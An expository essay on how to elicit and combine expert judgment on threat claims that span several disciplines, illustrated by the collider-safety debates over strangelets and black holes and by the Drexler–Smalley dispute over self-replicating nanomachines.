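# Eliciting expert judgment on threat mechanisms that no single discipline owns

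## Why some threat claims have no expert, and four ways to ask for a judgment

A cross-disciplinary threat claim is a claim that something could cause great harm through steps that belong to different sciences. A link is a step that a single discipline can judge, and the claim is true only if every link holds. One example is the claim that an asteroid of a certain size would starve much of the world. An impact physicist can estimate how much dust the collision would throw up, an atmospheric scientist how long the dust would stay aloft, a climatologist how far the ground would cool, a crop scientist how much of the harvest would fail, and an economist whether stocks and trade could cover the shortfall. None of them is an expert on the whole claim, so anyone who needs a verdict has to assemble it from people who each know a part.

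People who assess the risks of AI often run into such claims, because many of their scenarios give an advanced system a technology that nobody has built. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, lists nanotechnology among the destructive technologies that rapid AI progress could bring, along with "technologies we haven't yet concretely anticipated". The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that a superintelligence, meaning a system that outperforms people at virtually every cognitive task, might quickly uncover dangers that people would otherwise have needed centuries to find. The online *Resources for Chapter 6* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book which argues that such a system would kill everyone, mentions the objection that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics. That is true, but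 it takes physicists and chemists to judge whether a given mechanism would break them, and expertise in machine learning doesn't help. A claim also has to name its links before anyone can judge it, which a claim about an unanticipated technology can't do.

### Why specialists pass these claims by

Each specialist sees one link in the chain, and professional norms discourage them from judging the rest. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) quotes the preface in which the physicist Erwin Schrödinger excused himself for writing a book on biology, since people expect a scientist not to write on any topic of which he is not a master. Courtrooms hold experts to a stricter standard. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* argues that expert witnesses must keep to their own field, and that a witness who adds "I am not speaking as an expert here" has still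 overstepped. Someone who follows this rule gives a sound answer about one link but doesn't assess the whole chain. An analyst who finds no published verdict on a threat claim should therefore not be reassured, because a verdict would probably be missing whether the claim was sound or absurd.

The work also earns little credit. Nielsen expects efforts to build up society's defences against dangerous technology to be less well paid and less prestigious, in the short term, than work on AI models. A materials scientist who agrees to check one step of somebody else's doomsday scenario probably gets even less out of it, since the most likely finding is "almost certainly not", which leaves little to publish. Ballantyne suspects, however, that deans and grant agencies tempt researchers out of their fields by funding interdisciplinary work.

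Experts may also worry about their reputations. The chemist Linus Pauling had two Nobel Prizes when he announced that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers ran studies, found no such effect and dismissed him as a crackpot. Threat claims about AI also carry a stigma. Nielsen, who takes the danger seriously, complains that much of the writing on it is bombastic and confuses plausible fiction with fact. In an earlier essay, *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he observed that people in this debate change their minds about small things but seldom about large ones, where they tend to follow their friends. He thought this was often sensible because the arguments on both sides are so weak. A chemist who offers a careful opinion on one link in a threat claim can expect each camp to treat it as taking a side.

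The last reason is that discussing a threat may do harm. Nielsen recalls Ted Taylor, a leading American nuclear weapons designer, who told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. Even that refusal, once in print, helped to prompt at least two people to work on designs. Biologists pursued some basic elements of mirror bacteria (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules) out of curiosity, and many of them later joined in a public warning. The blog post *Some thoughts about epistemic hiding* (2022) asks whether experts who should not speak outside their field have a matching duty to speak inside it. If they do, the duty covers the individual links in a threat mechanism, but no expert's field covers the whole mechanism.

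### What a layperson can learn from experts

The analyst faces an old philosophical problem. In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other when he has no opinions in the field that he is confident enough to rely on. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help: the arguments the two experts make, the agreement of other experts, assessments by "meta-experts" (including those who grant credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

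An expert's arguments help a novice less than one might hope, because most of what the expert says in support of a conclusion is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether it is true. The novice can still watch how experts respond to each other. If one expert has a rebuttal for every point and the other never has one, that is some sign that the first knows more, though a smooth talker can give the same impression.

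Agreement among experts is harder to weigh, and Goldman works through the mathematics. The weight of an endorsement depends on how much more likely the expert is to believe the claim if it is true than if it is false. Suppose the expert is three times as likely. A novice who starts at even odds and hears one such expert endorse the claim moves to 3 to 1, or 75%. A second expert of the same quality who reached the view separately moves the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. A second expert who simply follows the first would have agreed in either case, so the ratio for the second endorsement is one and the odds stay at 3 to 1. Someone who echoes the first expert only 40% of the time also adds nothing if that rate is the same whether the claim is true or false. The second expert's agreement is evidence only if they had some chance of catching the first one's mistake. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*,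 replies that the general principle behind this is false and that the formal argument for it needs an illegitimate assumption. He agrees, however, that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea.

On interests and biases, Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Outsiders can at least trace funding, but a bias that runs through a whole discipline is much harder for them to spot, because the colleagues who might correct it share it.

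That leaves track records, which he thinks may be the best evidence. A novice can check a record in an unfamiliar field by waiting to see whether the expert's predictions come true. In the year 2000 only an astronomer could say whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. An expert who keeps being right about such things must have some knowledge that the rest of us lack.

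*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic. A novice can try to judge either the issue or the people. Goldman and his successors chose the people because judging the issue looked hopeless, but the paper casts doubt on whether this choice reliably leads to better-justified beliefs. A threat claim with many links makes the problem worse. The crop scientist is a novice about impact physics, so the members of any panel the analyst might convene would face the same problem in judging each other. Hardly anyone has a track record on whole claims of this kind, either.

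### Experts outside their field

Ballantyne says it is usually a mistake for one specialist, however clever, to judge the whole chain. He calls a question "hybridized" when answering it takes evidence or skills from two or more fields. His example is the cause of the extinction that ended the Cretaceous period, a question that involves palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers. On his account, an expert has enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Someone who approaches a hybridized question from one field will lack the evidence, the skill or both in the others, and knowing this gives them reason to lower their confidence.

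A trespasser can defend himself by saying that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, or that his own evidence already settles the matter. Ballantyne thinks either is rarely true of a live dispute. The most common defence is that good thinking carries over from one subject to another, and he draws on psychological research to assess it. Skills do transfer when the new problem has the same underlying structure as the old one. In a 1941 experiment, schoolboys shot at an underwater target, and those who had first heard an explanation of how water bends light needed fewer shots when the experimenters moved the target to a new depth. But when other pupils were asked the age of the captain of a ship carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, about three quarters gave a number, even though the question contained no information about his age.

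Adults do this too. Admiral William Leahy told President Truman, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen points out that Leahy had even taught physics and chemistry, but his expertise was in a different kind of explosion.

In *Mind the guardrails*, Neil Levy and Varley are somewhat more sympathetic to trespassers. They think outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers allow, but that a justified outsider must also know whom to defer to and how.

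One option for the expert is to learn the other field, as the philosopher Alfred Mele did with the neuroscience of free will. That is admirable when there are two fields, but mastering five would take a career. Another option is to retreat to a narrower question inside one's own field, which works only if the large question "decomposes" into such pieces. Ballantyne also lets experts make conditional claims of the form "if the other field shows that this is true, then that follows." His final advice is never to trespass alone, and to have colleagues from the other fields test the answer. He admits that the expert then faces the novice's problem of telling whether a colleague speaks for the field.

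### From the links to the whole

Suppose a threat claim does decompose into five links, and a different specialist gives each link a probability of 0.7. How likely is the whole claim?

If the five links are independent, the claim's probability is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. But the specialists' estimates don't establish independence. Suppose there are ten equally likely ways the world could be. If all five links fail in the same three worlds, the claim holds in the other seven and its probability is 0.7. This happens when the links share a cause, as when a larger asteroid means more dust, deeper cold and worse harvests. Suppose instead that the first link fails in worlds one to three, the second in four to six, the third in seven to nine, the fourth in world ten and any two others, and the fifth in any three. Every specialist can still truthfully report 0.7, but at least one link fails in every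 world, so the claim's probability is zero.

These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. The upper limit is the probability of the least likely link. The lower limit is the sum of the links' probabilities, minus the number of links, plus one, or zero if the result is negative. Here are the limits for five links of equal probability.

| Each link | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
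|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.1 |

The bottom row is the worrying one. When every link is unlikely, multiplying the probabilities gives a reassuringly small number, which could be too small by a factor of ten thousand if the unlikely events tend to happen together.

An exact method is to ask the first specialist for the probability of the first link, the second for the probability of the second link given that the first holds, the third for the probability of the third given both, and so on. The product of their answers is the probability of the whole chain, however the links depend on one another. The method also keeps specialists within their own fields, since conditional statements are the kind that Ballantyne permits. But the crop scientist must now reason about a cold spell that the climatologist has specified, and may well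 misunderstand the specification. Somebody also has to draw the chain, and if that person leaves out a link, the claim will look too likely. If the same harm could come about by a second route, a low probability for the first does not mean that the overall danger is low.

### Four ways to ask

Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting and combining chosen experts' estimates of quantities or probabilities, with their uncertainty. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a version in which each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. The organisers receive a number and a range for each quantity, usually with reasons. They may count all experts equally or use performance weighting, which gives more influence to those who did well on test questions with known answers.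 The procedure suits single links, but it is laborious and takes weeks or months. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used estimates from nine cybersecurity experts. One ransomware model had ten risk factors at five levels of AI capability, so it called for 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and a rationale.

In a Delphi study, experts answer in repeated anonymous rounds. Between rounds they see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces the method to work published in 1963 and treats later elicitation protocols as its descendants. The methods do overlap, and both of the AI studies just described used a modified Delphi. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 experts, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. For each risk, the experts assigned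 probabilities to levels of harm in the next five years under two scenarios, one of which assumed pragmatic and cost-effective countermeasures. They also rated how vulnerable seven types of actor and 14 industries were, and said who should be responsible for mitigation. A Delphi study produces a group judgment and a record of how it changed. Participants have seen one another's answers by the later rounds, so whether their convergence adds evidence depends on Goldman's question about followers. This worry is stronger for panels of simulated experts, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* used alongside human ones, because several copies of one language model are likely to make the same mistakes.

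A red-team panel is a group assigned to attack a claim of danger or safety. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, describes a small exercise of this kind in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* With an engineer and a mathematician, he started from the hypothesis that no scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively a threat of human extinction. They tested it against nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, and ended up less sure of it, judging extinction very hard to bring about but not impossible. Such a panel produces an argument with its weak points marked, but seldom a probability. One scenario that survives scrutiny is enough to overturn a claim of safety, whereas failure to find one may only mean that the panel did not think of it. How the panel frames the question also matters. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*,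 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on such threats, objected that an AI which had already taken control could take as long as it needed to complete the extinction.

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for stated events, and the organisers score them once each question resolves, meaning that its answer is known. Entrants need not be specialists, and some of the best are superforecasters, generalists who were among the most accurate in earlier tournaments. Organisers can also ask for conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another occurs. Threat claims that involve a chain of events need forecasts of this kind. A tournament produces both probabilities and evidence of how accurate the forecasters are, but only for questions that resolve in time. Forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 between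 0 and 10%, and Vermeer's team doubted that such figures were of much use for policy.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If it rains on about eight in ten of the days for which a forecaster gave an 80% chance of rain, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome set at 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

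- 80% and it rains: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- 80% and it stays dry: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Scorers average this over many questions, and a lower average is better. Ten forecasts of an 80% chance of rain, with eight wet days, average 0.16. Someone who answers 50% to every question always gets 0.25. If half of the events happen, that person is perfectly calibrated but their forecasts are useless, so calibration alone does not make a good forecaster.

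The score barely distinguishes between very different forecasts of a rare catastrophe. Say one forecaster gives an event a chance of 1 in 100, another gives it 1 in 10,000, and it does not happen. Their scores differ by about 0.0001, although the first forecaster's estimate is a hundred times higher. It would take several hundred comparable questions to tell which of them was closer to the truth.

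## Strange matter and black holes: physicists assess their own colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. That July, Scientific American printed a reader's letter about whether it might create a black hole, with a reply by the physicist Frank Wilczek. He dismissed black holes but mentioned that the collider might conceivably produce "strangelets", lumps of a hypothetical form of matter. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes a surge of media inquiries that followed. By the end of July, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the laboratory's director had asked Wilczek and three other physicists, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe and Jack Sandweiss, for a report.

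The director picked a few experts, who read the literature, did some calculations and gave a verdict. He did not use elicitation, a Delphi study, a red-team panel or a tournament. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, took much the same approach in 2003 and 2008 for its Large Hadron Collider (LHC).

### The strangelet claim

Ordinary nuclei consist of two types of quark, called up and down. Strange matter would also contain a heavier type, the strange quark, and some theorists have speculated that it might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. If so, a strangelet with negative charge could attract a nucleus and absorb it, capture electrons until it was negative again, and absorb another, until it had eaten the planet. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, listed four conditions for this, and doubted each of them:

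- Strange matter must be stable in bulk. Searches have found no sign of any.
- Small lumps must last long enough to do harm. Surface effects should make them fall apart.
- The stable form must have negative charge. Theory strongly favours a positive charge, and a positive strangelet would just gather a cloud of electrons and sit there.
- A collision must be able to make one. Strangelets are cold by nuclear standards and the collisions are extremely hot, so this would be like making an ice cube in a furnace.

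For one representative strangelet, a model of how such lumps form gave a chance of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ over RHIC's planned ten years.

The panel argued that several independent theoretical arguments would all have to fail before anything went wrong. The physicist Calogero (2001), in *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?*, was not convinced that they were independent. Whether strangelets are stable, what charge they have and how easily they form all depend on how hundreds of quarks behave when bound together, which nobody can calculate reliably. One surprise about that behaviour could undermine several of the arguments at once. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in a parallel paper from CERN, *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, also thought that theory could not settle the question, and looked for evidence that depended on it less.

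### The cosmic-ray argument

That evidence comes from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that include heavy nuclei such as iron. They have been colliding with other matter for billions of years, often at higher energies than any accelerator can reach. The argument is that if such collisions could start a catastrophe, we should see the damage.

The Brookhaven panel applied this to the Moon, which has iron in its soil and no atmosphere to shield it. The panel estimated that iron nuclei with at least the energy of earlier heavy-ion accelerators strike iron nuclei in the lunar surface about 6 × 10¹⁰ times a second, or about 10²⁸ times over the Moon's lifetime. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions. Since the Moon still exists, the chance that any one collision produces a deadly strangelet can't be much more than 1 in 10²⁸. Multiplying that by the number of RHIC collisions gives an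 upper limit of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ for the whole experiment.

At RHIC two nuclei meet head-on at equal speed, so whatever they produce may be almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus on the Moon, the debris flies onward at nearly the speed of light. Dar and colleagues pointed out that a strangelet moving that fast would probably break into harmless pieces when it next hit something. The Moon could therefore have survived even if slow strangelets were deadly.

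Jaffe and colleagues allowed for these losses and still got a limit of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ under their preferred assumptions. But the limit weakened as they required the lunar collisions to resemble RHIC's more closely, and it disappeared when they required gold nuclei at full RHIC energy.

Dar and colleagues looked instead for natural collisions whose products move slowly. Two cosmic rays occasionally collide almost head-on in space at nearly equal energies. Any strangelet they made would slow to a stop in the gas between the stars, enter a newly forming star and consume it, probably in something like a supernova explosion. The number of supernovae therefore limits how many strangelets these collisions could be producing.

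Let *p* be the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow strangelet. The three physicists calculated that a typical star would contain about 10¹⁶*p* strangelets, based on the density of cosmic rays and the volume of gas that goes into a star. A galaxy with 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars would then lose about 2.5 × 10¹⁶*p* stars a year over ten billion years. Astronomers see at most about five supernovae per galaxy per thousand years, and would have noticed if an unknown process had raised that rate by half, or 0.0025 a year. *p* is therefore less than 10⁻¹⁹. With 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the risk from RHIC is below 2 in a billion per year.

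This reassurance draws on cosmic-ray measurements, galactic magnetic fields, star formation and supernova counts, so it is as cross-disciplinary as the threat it answers. It also has a loophole. If a strangelet lives for longer than a ten-millionth of a second but decays long before a star can form around it, no stars explode, yet a strangelet made at RHIC has time to come to rest and start growing. The Moon argument avoids this loophole but has the problem with speed. Under the worst assumption in each case, observation provides no limit. Jaffe and colleagues conceded this in a revised version of their report. They called the assumptions contrived, pointed out that a loophole in a limit does not make strangelets any more likely, and relied on the theoretical case instead.

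The physicists found it much easier to address a different fear, that a collision could tip empty space into a lower-energy state and destroy everything in a bubble expanding at the speed of light. The speed of the debris doesn't matter in this scenario, and about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have taken place in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, without setting off such a bubble.

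### Black holes and dense stars

*Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003), the report of a CERN panel, found no basis for any conceivable threat. Five years later CERN commissioned an update, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). In the meantime, theorists had become more interested in the idea that space has extra dimensions. If it does, gravity might be strong enough at tiny distances for the LHC to make microscopic black holes.

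Cosmic rays again look reassuring. Ellis and colleagues estimated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have hit the Earth, the equivalent of about a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes. Physicists also expect any such black hole to evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation. But no experiment had been sensitive enough to detect that radiation directly, so Giddings and Mangano asked, in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), what would happen if the black holes were stable.

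Electrical forces would slow any stable, charged black holes made by cosmic rays and stop them inside the Earth and the Sun. They would have been accumulating there for billions of years, evidently without doing any harm. A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray, however, could pass straight through the Earth, whereas one made at the LHC might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. The Earth's survival therefore shows little about the danger from stable, neutral black holes.

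White dwarfs and neutron stars fill this gap. These remnants of dead stars are so dense that even a neutral black hole would come to a stop inside one. How fast it would then grow depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its extra-dimensional form to its familiar one. If that distance is less than about 200 ångströms (20 billionths of a metre), a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun dies. If it is more than about 15 ångströms, black holes would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see and know to be at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so at least one of these arguments applies at any distance. Where Giddings and Mangano were unsure, they also chose assumptions that would overstate the danger, such as the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars.

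The 2008 group also had new evidence about strangelets. RHIC had by then collided copper nuclei, which are close in size to iron, and the model that described gold collisions also described these. The particles' velocities were consistent with what the Brookhaven panel had assumed, or more widely spread. These results supported two assumptions behind the Moon argument, but they came from running the machine whose safety was in question.

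A new collider needs its own analysis. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) repeats the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy, and covers some astrophysical sources of black holes that earlier work had left out.

### What counts as safe enough

None of the panels began by asking how small the risk had to be. The Cambridge physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, thought this was their mistake. He multiplied the upper limits on the risk by the six billion people then alive. The table shows his calculation applied to RHIC's planned ten years of operation.

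| Evidence | Highest risk it allows | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, counting iron collisions at lower energies | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Stars, if strangelets destroy them quickly | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Stars, if the destruction is very slow | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon, counting only gold, at lower energies | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon, counting only iron at RHIC energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
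| Moon, counting only gold at RHIC energy | no limit | everyone |

In the first version of its report, the Brookhaven panel said that limits of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". After criticism, the panel said it was not trying to decide what limit would be acceptable, as Kent (2000) noted in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. The laboratory's website still directed readers to the unrevised version in April 2003. Dar and colleagues made a similar mistake when they wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their limit of 2 in a billion per year would allow the Earth's destruction to become likely over that period.

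Kent guessed that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. On ordinary principles of risk aversion, he argued, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain death of the expected number of victims. Multiplying the risk by the world's population is a standard calculation, though De Rújula told New Scientist that it was "absurd". British policy on nuclear waste was far stricter than the physicists had been. Regulators wanted operators to keep reducing the risk from a disposal site until it was below one in a million per year, even where an accident would kill only about five people. Applying the same standard to the death of everyone on Earth gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, or 10⁻²² if future generations count.

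A limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ is an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it. If current theory is right, the risk is zero, and a weak limit shows only that this evidence cannot provide reassurance by itself. Kent deliberately left the theoretical arguments out of his assessment, so his paper criticizes the panels' standards of proof but does not argue that RHIC was dangerous.

Kent considered the reply that the benefits of the research may outweigh the risk. He partly accepted this, but said that it is a reason to take a risk, not to call it negligible. Another reply is the "asteroid test", which accepts an experiment if it is less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid is. The asteroid risk is roughly one in a billion per year. Many thoughtful people like this test. Kent answered that everyone alive will die within about 120 years anyway, but we wouldn't excuse an industry that killed 10,000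 bystanders a year because that number is small compared with all other deaths. He wanted society to agree on limits for acceptable risk before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and to bring in experts with no stake in it.

### Who sat on the panels

All three members of the 1999 CERN team belonged to the laboratory's theory division. CERN described the 2003 panel as independent, and one of its six members worked at CERN. Four of the five members of the 2008 group worked there, including Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the black-hole paper on which the group relied.

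Calogero complained that many colleagues with whom he discussed the matter cared more about public relations than about getting the facts across. He proposed two groups of competent experts. A "blue team" would try to make an objective assessment, while a "red team" would make a genuine effort to prove that the experiment was dangerous. The blue team could then reply, perhaps by showing that the red team needed too many far-fetched assumptions, and whoever had to decide could follow the debate. As far as he knew, nobody had done this for RHIC. He also said that he would be disturbed if spending on risk assessment came to less than a few per cent of spending on the experiment. (Researchers have since proposed opposed teams for climate engineering, and some of those who warned about mirror bacteria first tried to refute the danger.)

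Few people who understand heavy-ion collisions have no stake in seeing them happen. Calogero accepted that only experts could assess the risk and trusted their unanimous opinion that there was no danger. The CERN theorists had a stake and still found the flaw in Brookhaven's Moon argument. But people outside the panel found the important mistakes. The panel credited the point about decaying strangelets to correspondence with Kent and W. Wagner, who had written the original letter to Scientific American.

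Plaga (2008), in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*, acted as an unofficial red team for the LHC, arguing that some risk remained from black holes that decay slowly. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, raised five objections. Plaga answered them in an appendix and stood by his conclusion. Like Goldman's novice, a layperson would struggle to judge this exchange, because each side has a rebuttal and the rebuttals concern five-dimensional black holes. Cartlidge (2010), in *Law and the end of the world*, profiled an American lawyer who thought that courts should be prepared to intervene.

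### The chance that the argument is wrong

In a talk at Oxford, Mangano mentioned a probability of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that such a number is much more likely to rest on a mistake than to be true. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg had already expressed the same idea as a formula in *Probing the Improbable* (2008).

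Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the safety argument is sound. If X happens, it happens either with a sound argument or with a flawed one, so its probability is the sum of the two cases:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

Splitting each term into a probability and a conditional probability, as for the links of a chain, gives:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X|A), the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose that this is one in a billion, that there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be one in a thousand if it were:

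P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 0.000000001 + 0.000001

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and 99.9% of it comes from the possible flaw. Even if the report's figure were 10⁻⁴⁰ instead of 10⁻⁹, the total would still be about one in a million.

Is one in a thousand a fair guess for the chance of a flaw? Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny that papers in top journals do. They also counted about 30 steps in the supernova argument. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. If collisions did destroy planets, only people on surviving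 planets could consider the question, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They repaired the argument and got an upper limit on the risk of 10⁻¹² per year.

The other one-in-a-thousand figure, the risk if the argument fails, is much harder to defend. Ord and colleagues simply assume it, and admit we have very little idea what the value should be. Here is what happens when this figure changes and the other two stay the same.

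| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The objection that this figure is arbitrary is correct. The overall risk rises and falls with the guess, so "one in a million" is an illustration, not an estimate of the danger from any collider. The guess may well be too high, since many errors in a long calculation don't change its conclusion. But the objection doesn't justify the report's figure of one in a billion. Anyone who uses that figure has to believe that the risk would be no more than about one in a million even if the argument were wrong, and they need a reason for believing this other than the argument itself.

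For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of catastrophe if it was flawed would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had shown this, and concluded that the 2008 report should not be the final assessment of the collider's safety.

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid every action that nobody can prove safe, such as dropping a pencil. When there is no plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) addresses a related worry, known as Pascal's mugging, that anyone could block anything by claiming a large enough disaster. It answers that the probabilities people claim for AI are very far from tiny. Another objection is that doubt about an argument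 could lower the risk as easily as raise it. That's true of a risk near 50%, but a risk of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. Even if there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and the report's figure is the right one to use, the weighted average of the two answers is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

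They recommend using several arguments that do not fail together. As with the links of a threat claim, multiplying the arguments' small chances of failure is misleading if a single mistake could invalidate them all. The black-hole case does well by this standard. If black holes do not evaporate, the process that would strip them of their charge probably does not work either, because it relies on similar physics. They would then stay charged and stop inside the Earth, so the Earth's survival is good evidence of safety if the evaporation argument fails. The argument from dense stars covers the remaining possibilities, but it and the argument from the Earth both depend on measurements of cosmic rays, so a serious error in those measurements could weaken both.

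## Self-replicating nanomachines: a claim between chemistry, physics and engineering

In 1986 the American engineer K. Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a popular book about machines the size of large molecules. He called them assemblers and expected them to build almost anything, including more assemblers, by putting atoms or molecules in the right places. After 30 rounds of doubling, one assembler would have become more than a billion, so machines too small to see might together do the work of a factory. The copying might also get out of control. In the scenario later called "grey goo", assemblers escape, feed on whatever they find and copy themselves until they have consumed much of the living world. Drexler raised this danger himself, in a chapter called "Engines of Destruction".

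Physicists could judge the risk from colliders by looking at cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions for billions of years. The nearest natural equivalent of an assembler is a bacterium, but people disagreed about how much we can infer from bacteria about a machine made of something like diamond.

### Whose question it was

The journalist Simson Garfinkel found that the director of a laboratory at Cornell used "nanotechnology" to mean making chips at ever smaller sizes, while a chemist at MIT used it to mean synthetic organic chemistry. Drexler meant something else, and his claim depends on at least five questions, each belonging to a different field. A chemist can judge whether pushing two molecules together makes the intended bond. A surface physicist knows whether a laboratory could do this and see the result. Other physicists would have to judge whether stiff parts that small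 would still fit and slide while heat shakes them, and engineers would have to judge whether billions of them could work together without errors piling up. A biologist would have to say whether such a machine could sustain itself outdoors.

The claim also changed over time. *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* traces its history and comes from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to prepare society for such technologies. In 1981 he proposed positioning molecules mechanically to control where they react. In 1986 he described assemblers that would bond atoms "in virtually any stable pattern". He published a technical book, *Nanosystems*, in 1992, and by 2004 he was emphasising desktop factories over microscopic machines that copy themselves. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, separates the mobile assemblers of 1986 from the later,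 more detailed proposal and lists the best-known criticisms under the 1986 version. GiveWell notes that Drexler considers his analysis of the assemblers more uncertain than his analysis of the later proposal.

### Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University, became interested in nanotechnology by reading *Engines of Creation*. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in September 2001, he argued that assemblers would not work. The subtitle's answer to how soon they would arrive was "never". He had two objections. The first was that a reaction involves many atoms at once, so an assembler would need many fingers to control them, and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit into the space. The second was that the fingers would be sticky, because an atom that had bonded to one might not come off.

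Drexler replied with an open letter in April 2003. Chemical & Engineering News printed it that December with three more letters. Baum (2003) introduced the letters in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

Drexler first replied that his assemblers had no such fingers. A tool would hold a reactive molecule and bring it to the right spot, and the atoms inside the molecule would stay in place because they are bonded to each other. Enzymes also work without fingers, as do ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins. This is a good answer to the objection as Smalley had put it, but anyone who knew only the 1986 book, which described arranging atoms in almost any pattern, could easily have made Smalley's mistake. Smalley took the letter as a concession that fingers were impossible, and said the objection also applied to molecules because they contain even more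 atoms to control.

Smalley agreed that an assembler using something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he said that enzymes work only in water, and that living things cannot make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. If the assembler did not use water, he said, Drexler would have to explain a chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Smalley was criticizing a water-based machine that Drexler hadn't proposed, since Drexler had mentioned enzymes only as an analogy. His claim that enzymes work only in water was also too strong. A US National Research Council committee later pointed out that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis doesn't operate in a watery environment.

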